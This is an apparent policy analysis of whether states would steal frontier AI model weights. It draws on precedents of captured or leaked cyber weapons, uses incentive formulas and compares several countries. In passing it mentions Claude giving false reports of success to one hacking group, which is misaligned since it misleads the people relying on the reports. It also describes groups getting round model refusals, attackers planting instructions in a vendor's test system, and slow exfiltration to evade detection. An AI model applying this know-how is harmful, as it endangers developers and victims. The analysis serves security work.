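The Chinese group APT31 seems to have had the original program files. Check Point suggested that APT31 could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, when both groups were inside the same third party's network, or by attacking the Equation Group's own systems. Check Point could not determine which explanation was right.

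Later users of EternalBlue, an Equation Group exploit, got it from a leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained it. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. FireEye, a security company, also found signs that APT28 had used EternalBlue to spread through hotel networks that summer.

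North Korea and Russia paid nothing for an exploit that worked on any unpatched computer. These cases show how quickly a state will use another country's weapon once it is available, but not what either country would have spent to get it.

### States that broke in and took tools

Russian hackers have taken tools directly from their owners at least twice. In December 2020 FireEye announced that an intruder had stolen the programs FireEye used to test its customers' defences. They ranged from simple scripts to complete attack frameworks, but none contained an exploit for an unknown flaw. The intruder got in through a compromised update to SolarWinds' network software. The United States later blamed the SolarWinds campaign on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the agency behind Midnight Blizzard.

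The theft of the tools does not show that Russia attacked FireEye to get them. FireEye said that the intruder mainly looked for information about some of its government customers, and a spy who already has access to a network may copy whatever looks valuable. When FireEye announced the theft, it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools. It also published methods for detecting them, which made them less useful.

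The other case is closer to a break-in to steal tools. In October 2019 the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described how Turla, a Russian group, had entered the systems of Iranian hackers. Turla took lists of the Iranians' victims, their passwords, and the code it needed to build its own versions of an Iranian program called Neuron. It also used the Iranians' servers to install its own software on computers the Iranians had already compromised. Turla probably valued access to those victims more than the code, but it was willing to attack another state's hackers, and it kept their tools.

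| Tools | Original owner | How the new user got them | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoublePulsar variant | Equation Group | Probably rebuilt from captured traffic | Buckeye (China) |
| EpMe, copied as Jian | Equation Group | Probably captured during an attack; theft at the source possible | APT31 (China) |
| EternalBlue | Equation Group | Public leak | North Korea and Russia |
| Security-testing tools | FireEye | Break-in, apparently for other information | Russian intelligence; no reuse seen when FireEye announced the theft |
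| Neuron | Iranian hackers | Break-in to the Iranians' systems | Turla (Russia) |

### Would weights follow the same path?

The tools that Buckeye and probably APT31 captured had to run on the victim's computer or pass through its network, where a careful defender could record them. If a unit attacked a ministry with Claude, the ministry's staff could recover the commands Claude sent but not its weights, which would stay on the host's servers. Learning from a model's recorded output is much closer to distillation than to stealing weights. The histories of Buckeye and Jian therefore suggest that states would be willing to use a copied model, which is different from being willing to steal one.

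Self-hosted models can be an exception. UNC6508 ran an open-weight model inside systems it had broken into, where a defender could have found and copied it. The defender would have gained nothing, because anyone could already download that model. But a state that ran a private model this way would take the same risk the Equation Group did.

Leaks are a better comparison because leaked weights would spread much as EternalBlue did. States would very probably use a frontier model's weights if somebody published them. State-linked groups already use foreign open-weight models, as APT28 did with Qwen. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had also built a chatbot on an early version of Meta's Llama. Unlike EternalBlue, which ran on an ordinary computer, a leaked frontier model would need several servers. That requirement would probably deter some criminals but not a government.

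Size makes weights harder to carry away. The time a thief needs to copy a file out of a network is:

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ transfer speed in bits per second

The main WannaCry program was about 3.7 megabytes, so copying it at 100 megabits per second would take a third of a second. Copying a model with 1.05 terabytes of weights at that speed would take about 23 hours. A thief who slowed the transfer to 10 megabits per second to avoid attention would need nearly ten days, or 97 days at 1 megabit per second. After 97 days, open-weight models would have caught up with much of the stolen model's capability.

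Developers can use the size of model weights to help protect them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, because their size makes an unusual flow easier to spot and stop. The NSA could not protect an exploit this way, since anyone could carry it out of the building on the smallest memory stick. However, size alone would not stop a capable espionage group. GTG-20006 collected hundreds of gigabytes from its victims, and a thief who managed to compress the weights to four bits per parameter before removing them would have to move only about half a terabyte.

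Exploits and model weights also lose their value differently. Once a software company fixes the flaw behind an exploit, customers who install the fix are safe from it. A developer can't disable a stolen model with an update, so the thief's copy keeps working and only gradually loses its advantage as better models are released. In this respect, weights are more attractive to steal than exploits.

These precedents are good evidence that a state would use another country's model if it had the weights, but much weaker evidence that it would attempt a difficult break-in to get them. Buckeye probably picked up its tools from attacks it was watching, and North Korea downloaded EternalBlue. Turla's attack on the Iranians is the best counterexample, but its targets were other hackers, whose systems may have been much easier to break into than those of a well-guarded AI developer.

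Thefts of source code are better evidence of how much effort state hackers will put into stealing files. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. In March 2024 Microsoft said that Midnight Blizzard had used information stolen from the company's email to reach some of its source code. State-linked groups can therefore break into the best-defended technology companies and take valuable files. But source code can help spies find flaws in products that thousands of their other targets use. Weights would be worth stealing only for the work the model could do, and hackers could use models they didn't have to steal for most of the work they are known to have given AI.

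## Does access through an API lower or raise the incentive to steal weights?

Stolen weights are worth only what they add to the best substitute, and hosted access makes the substitutes better. But renting could also lead a state to want its own copy, for example after a provider has published an account of its spies' work. A formula helps to compare the two effects. Theft pays when:

chance of success × (value of the weights − value of the best alternative) > cost of the operation + expected penalty

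The chance of success is the chance that the state gets a complete copy of the weights and runs it. For the best-equipped attackers, that chance may not be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers, and notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence governments have. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is a lower standard than keeping out a leading state. Others have made no public commitment.

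The value of stolen weights to a state is everything it expects to gain from its copy, minus the cost of the hardware. Much of that gain may have nothing to do with hacking. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that weights alone would reveal much about how a developer does its research. But he sees decent value in stealing a model that its developer still keeps internal, if the model greatly speeds up AI research. A country that was behind could then use the model to catch up.

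A state's best alternative to stealing weights is the legal or illegal substitute that leaves it best off after accounting for price and risks. This might be a hosted account, an open-weight model or both.

To steal weights, a state has to commit staff and tools, use up any unknown software flaws the attack relies on, and give up other targets. Banerjee adds that a thief might get only one chance, because developers would tighten their security afterwards, but concedes that attackers may well get several. If there is only one, a state that uses it on today's model gives up a better model later, and that loss also counts against the operation.

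The expected penalty is the chance that someone traces the theft to the state, multiplied by the damage that would follow, such as sanctions or retaliation. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy if someone published it or sold access to it. A spy agency that kept the copy to itself would run less risk of being caught this way.

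Suppose a theft has a 20 per cent chance of success, and its cost and expected penalty total 10 units of value. If the weights are worth 100 and hosted access is worth 60, the expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8, which is too little to make theft worthwhile. Now suppose the developer trains a stronger model worth 160 and withholds it, while the best alternative stays at 60. The expected gain rises to 0.2 × (160 − 60) = 20, and theft becomes worthwhile. Under these assumptions, theft breaks even when the weights are worth 50 more than the best alternative. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published estimates of the real values.

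### How access could lower the incentive

Hosted access gives state hackers less reason to steal weights, because they don't need stolen weights for any script, translation or exploit that they get from a rented model.

The best counterargument is that a hosted model may refuse the tasks a state wants most. It could help with nine tasks in ten but refuse the one that would get the state into a ministry's network. Counting tasks would then make API access look like a better substitute for stolen weights than it is. This argument is stronger for difficult exploits than for phishing or programming, where groups have usually found a way round refusals.

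Access is also cheap for a government. Google found that the cost of premium models and powerful computing is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reports, but that barrier matters more to criminals than to governments. Stealing weights also removes only the cost of the model, and the thief then has to supply all the computing.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) extends this point to a scenario in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead have their models use 100 times as much computing to answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training and would still have to pay for the computing behind each answer. The cost of training a model of any given ability falls by a factor of about four each year. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, so at that rate, training a model to match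 it two years later would cost about $5 million.

This argument is strongest for a thief who wants to serve as many users as a commercial provider does. A hacking unit might run only a few hundred agents and could let them think for a long time. The argument also depends on training costs levelling off. If they keep rising, stealing the weights would save a thief more and more work.

Renting access also gives hackers each new version as soon as the provider releases it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Nevo, who led RAND's report on weights, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) raise the question of how long a stolen model keeps its value once the next generation arrives.

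On the other hand, a unit that steals a model could keep renting access too, using the stolen copy for secret or forbidden work and a rented account for everything else. New versions also come with new safeguards, which can make a model less useful to an attacker even as its general ability rises. Zhipu, for instance, gave up on Fable and went back to an older Claude model. A stolen copy would keep working as it did when it was stolen.

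### How access could raise it

A hacking unit that has used a frontier model for a year can show its superiors how many targets it reached and how many staff it would have needed without the model. That evidence might help it win support for stealing the weights, since a government that has never used such a model can only guess what one is worth.

But the unit also learns from the same year of use how much it can get without stealing anything. If its estimates of the value of the weights and of hosted access rise by the same amount, its incentive to steal doesn't change. The incentive would rise only if the unit learned about an advantage that renting can't provide, for example by seeing how often refusals had stopped important operations. Experience can also lower expectations, as Claude's false reports of success may have done for GTG-1002.

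Regular use also builds workflows that depend on the model, so losing access becomes disruptive, but attackers can prepare for this. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and follows the instructions it returns. Its operators can replace the Gemini keys remotely, without reinstalling the malware. Google doesn't tie it to a state, but a state's programmers could easily build the same feature, and a ban would then disrupt their work less because they could change keys in minutes.

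Avoiding exposure to the provider is the most serious of these motives. Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how much a Russian unit revealed by renting access to a model. It names the group's malware for Windows, Android and iPhones, and describes Embassy Kit, the group's system for tricking diplomats into approving a login. It also describes a platform that secretly connected to victims' WhatsApp accounts, with read receipts switched off so that the victims would not notice. Ukrainian officials and their security staff can now look for these tools and techniques.

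A rough way to put a price on exposure is:

cost of exposure = chance that the provider notices × loss if it does

A unit that uses one model for everything loses more if it is detected, because a single investigation can uncover its tools, targets and methods together. Each published report also gives other units a reason to think detection is more likely than they had assumed. Providers might therefore push careful units away from hosted models by publicising the cases they detect. That doesn't mean they should stop publishing, because the reports also warn victims.

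One Chinese group, UNC6508, seems to have acted on this motive. It appears to have run open-weight models inside its victims' cloud systems. The group spies on academic, medical and military research institutions, and *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that earlier investigations found it had stayed in some research networks for more than a year. With operations that long, it has a lot to lose if a model provider examines its activity.

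UNC6508 is also the best evidence against the argument that hackers would steal weights to avoid exposure through an API, because it got its privacy by using models that anyone can download. Avoiding exposure is a reason to steal a closed model only if the open ones are too weak for the work.

Other groups seem willing to accept the exposure. In October 2026 the security company TrendAI described a suspected Chinese actor that ran Claude Code inside a victim's network to steal passwords and move between machines, Infosecurity Magazine reports. TrendAI attributes the intrusion, with low confidence, to the group Earth Lamia. The actor, which reached Claude through relay services, chose to let an American company's servers process a live intrusion even though capable Chinese models were available.

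Selling access can also make the weights easier to steal. *CloakLM* explains that developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, but serve them from many places, including rented chips and shared data centres. The weight files also stay the same through millions of requests. A thief therefore has more places to look for a popular model's weights and more time to steal them. A developer can limit this risk by serving its most dangerous model from a few well-guarded sites, but it could then serve fewer customers.

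### What happens when the numbers change

The table below starts from the example and changes one thing at a time. Theft is worthwhile if the expected gain is more than 10. In some rows, the state can also run an open-weight model worth 55 on its own machines.

| Situation | Best alternative | Expected gain | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Hosted access, 60 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | No |
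| Safeguards cut hosted access to 40; no good open model | Hosted access, 40 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Yes |
| Same safeguards; open model available | Open model, 55 | 0.2 × 45 = 9 | No |
| Exposure costs the renter 15; no good open model | Hosted access, 45 | 0.2 × 55 = 11 | Yes |
| Same exposure; open model available | Open model, 55 | 0.2 × 45 = 9 | No |
| An insider doubles the chance of success | Hosted access, 60 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | Yes |
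| Stronger model withheld | Hosted access, 60 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Yes |
| Stronger model withheld and better guarded | Hosted access, 60 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | No |

If a hosted model's safeguards become too strict, or a hacking unit fears that using it will expose them, the unit can use an open-weight model instead of stealing weights. Better safeguards on hosted models could therefore push a state towards theft mainly where open models are poor.

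On these assumptions, hosted access lowers the incentive to steal, but by much less when a good open model is available. If every provider closed its API, the expected gain from theft for a state with the open model would rise only from 8 to 9. If the open model were worth just 30, the gain would rise from 8 to 14, which would make theft worthwhile.

Time matters as well, because the thief's advantage ends when an open model catches up. Suppose the advantage is worth the same amount every month until then:

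months of use needed = (cost + expected penalty) ÷ (chance of success × monthly advantage)

If the ordinary model's advantage of 40 is spread over eight months, it is worth 5 a month, and the thief needs 10 ÷ (0.2 × 5) = 10 months of use to break even. The withheld model's advantage of 100, spread the same way, is worth 12.5 a month, so the thief needs four months. A thief who takes three months after release to steal a model and set it up would therefore break even only if open models lagged by at least 13 months for the ordinary model, or seven for the withheld one.

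Published estimates of the lag range from about four to eight months. With that lag, an ordinary release would almost never be worth stealing, and a withheld model would be a borderline case. But the calculation probably undervalues a short lead, because a hacking unit might find its best software flaws in the first few weeks and keep using them for years.

Policy can change several of these terms at once. Just Security argues that companies' technical defences haven't changed the incentives behind distillation and won't deter Chinese labs, and it recommends sanctions and trade restrictions. Such measures would raise the penalty for copying a model through its API. A government that relied on copied models might then find theft more attractive, unless it expected an even heavier penalty for stealing weights.

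### Restricted models as a partial test

Developers have begun to withhold their models' best hacking abilities from most customers, which creates a situation similar to the one in the example. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber ability, the highest level in its risk framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

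Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos, whereas OpenAI sells Astra widely but restricts what most customers can do with it. If Astra's public and full versions share the same weights, a thief who copied them from any machine serving ordinary customers might be able to recover the restricted abilities. The restrictions would then increase the incentive to steal the weights, and selling the model widely would make the theft easier.

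If the formula is right, we should expect states to try harder to get restricted models than ordinary ones. Two facts about Anthropic's models are relevant, but neither is conclusive.

Anthropic reports a lack of malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, but this doesn't tell us whether a state tried to steal their weights. State hackers may have been content with weaker models, or vetting and safeguards may have kept them out. A successful thief would run the model elsewhere, so that use wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records.

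The criminal group GTG-50020 also tried hard to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. The group used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million by selling the data or using it for extortion.

When the group moved on to AI companies, it got one vendor's keys by planting malicious instructions in the vendor's automated testing system. According to Anthropic, the keys came from customers' systems, and the group never compromised the company's own.

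The case is good evidence that a model becomes more attractive to some attackers when they can't buy access to it. It is weaker evidence about states or about weights, since a working key would have satisfied the group. The group reportedly tried to get in through vendors and stolen keys, so its failure doesn't show how well Anthropic's own systems would resist a break-in. An intelligence service could also recruit an employee or spend a year inside a supplier's network, which few criminals have the resources to do.

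A state would probably also try these easier routes before trying to steal the weights. Anthropic says that some groups seek restricted models through vendors, evaluators and programmes for trusted users, and a private chat group did get into a restricted Anthropic model with contractors' accounts. Suppose a state has an even chance of hijacking a trusted user's account, and that this access would be worth 120. If it failed, it would still have ordinary access worth 60. The alternative to theft would then be worth 90 on average, and the expected gain from stealing the withheld model would fall from 20 to 14. Theft would still be worthwhile, but it might not be if the state could reliably get such accounts.

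Private models provide a different test, because outsiders have no hosted version to use instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google saw both state-sponsored groups and extortionists targeting proprietary AI in the second quarter of 2026. UNC6508 targeted AI research at North American institutions. In a separate case, extortionists stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

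These cases only loosely fit the idea that attackers steal what they can't rent. An extortionist cares about what the owner will pay to keep a model private, and may never run it. UNC6508's interest in "AI research" could mean papers, data or code rather than weights. Still, that interest suggests that a state can want AI secrets that no subscription offers, even while it uses an open model for everyday work.

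### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The formula's results differ from state to state. The table's ratings are judgements based partly on the published cases and partly on general knowledge of each country. They cover only how much a state would gain from having the weights, not whether it could get them.

| State | Computing capacity | Domestic models | Need for secrecy | Interest in ordinary closed models | Interest in restricted models |
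|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large, but far below America's | About six months behind | High | Low to moderate | High |
| Russia | Limited, but enough for a hacking unit | Well behind | Very high | Moderate | High |
| Iran | Limited | Weak | High | Low | Moderate |
| North Korea | Very limited | Weak | High | Low | Low to moderate |

China has the best alternatives. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones and predicts that they will match Mythos within months. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Chinese security companies, including 360 Security Technology, already claim to have equivalent models. These claims may be mostly advertising, but if they are even roughly true, Mythos's weights would give China only a brief lead in hacking.

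China could also get more out of a stolen model than the others could. TrendAI's Tom Kellermann told Infosecurity Magazine that the country's advantage lies in the scale and coordination of its espionage groups, which share tools and even access to victims. One stolen copy might therefore serve many teams. It could also help Chinese AI companies with their research, but speeding up a whole industry's research would take chips away from other uses, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Running the model for a few hacking units would take little of China's supply.

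China's chance of success may be higher too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, says he is 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies are already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence beyond his confidence and his view that the companies vet their staff too lightly. If he is right, China might be in the position of the table's insider, for whom stealing even an ordinary model is worthwhile. One would then expect China to have taken some weights by now. It may have done so quietly, the spies may be unable to reach the weights, or China may not think an ordinary model is worth exposing them for.

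Russia probably has the strongest motive to steal weights for hacking. Its spies are working against Ukraine in wartime, and an American provider that catches them can pass what it learns to the authorities. Russia's own models are a poor substitute for the best American ones. Banerjee argues that Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. But an espionage unit would need only a few servers to run one.

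Russian units can still keep their work secret by running Chinese open-weight models themselves. They would depend on Chinese developers but not on Chinese servers, and a model they had already downloaded would keep working if relations with China worsened. The case for theft therefore depends on how much better a closed model would be at the hardest tasks. Russia seems to have a better chance than most states of stealing one, since Midnight Blizzard has already broken into Microsoft and accessed some of its source code.

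Iran's known uses of AI give it little reason to steal an ordinary model. Rented and open models can handle APT42's known tasks, as well as Iranian propaganda work, which according to ynet includes writing detailed prompts for image generators. A restricted model that was very good at finding software flaws would be more tempting, because Iran has fewer skilled people to find them by hand. But Iran would probably find it harder than Russia or China to break into a well-guarded developer, and a low chance of success offsets the model's greater value. In the example of the withheld model, theft is no longer worthwhile once the chance of success falls to 10 per cent.

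North Korea's incentive to steal weights is the hardest to judge. It has little computing power and would struggle to run a large model for many users, so the weights are probably worth less to it than to the other states. But its IT workers, hired under false identities, give it a well-tested way into foreign companies, and further sanctions might not deter a country already under so many. It might steal weights to sell. Banerjee suggests that another state could pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the price would stay that high if open models were only a couple of months behind. North Korea's hackers also already steal cryptocurrency on a large scale, and that is much easier to spend than weights, which would need a discreet buyer with the servers to run them.
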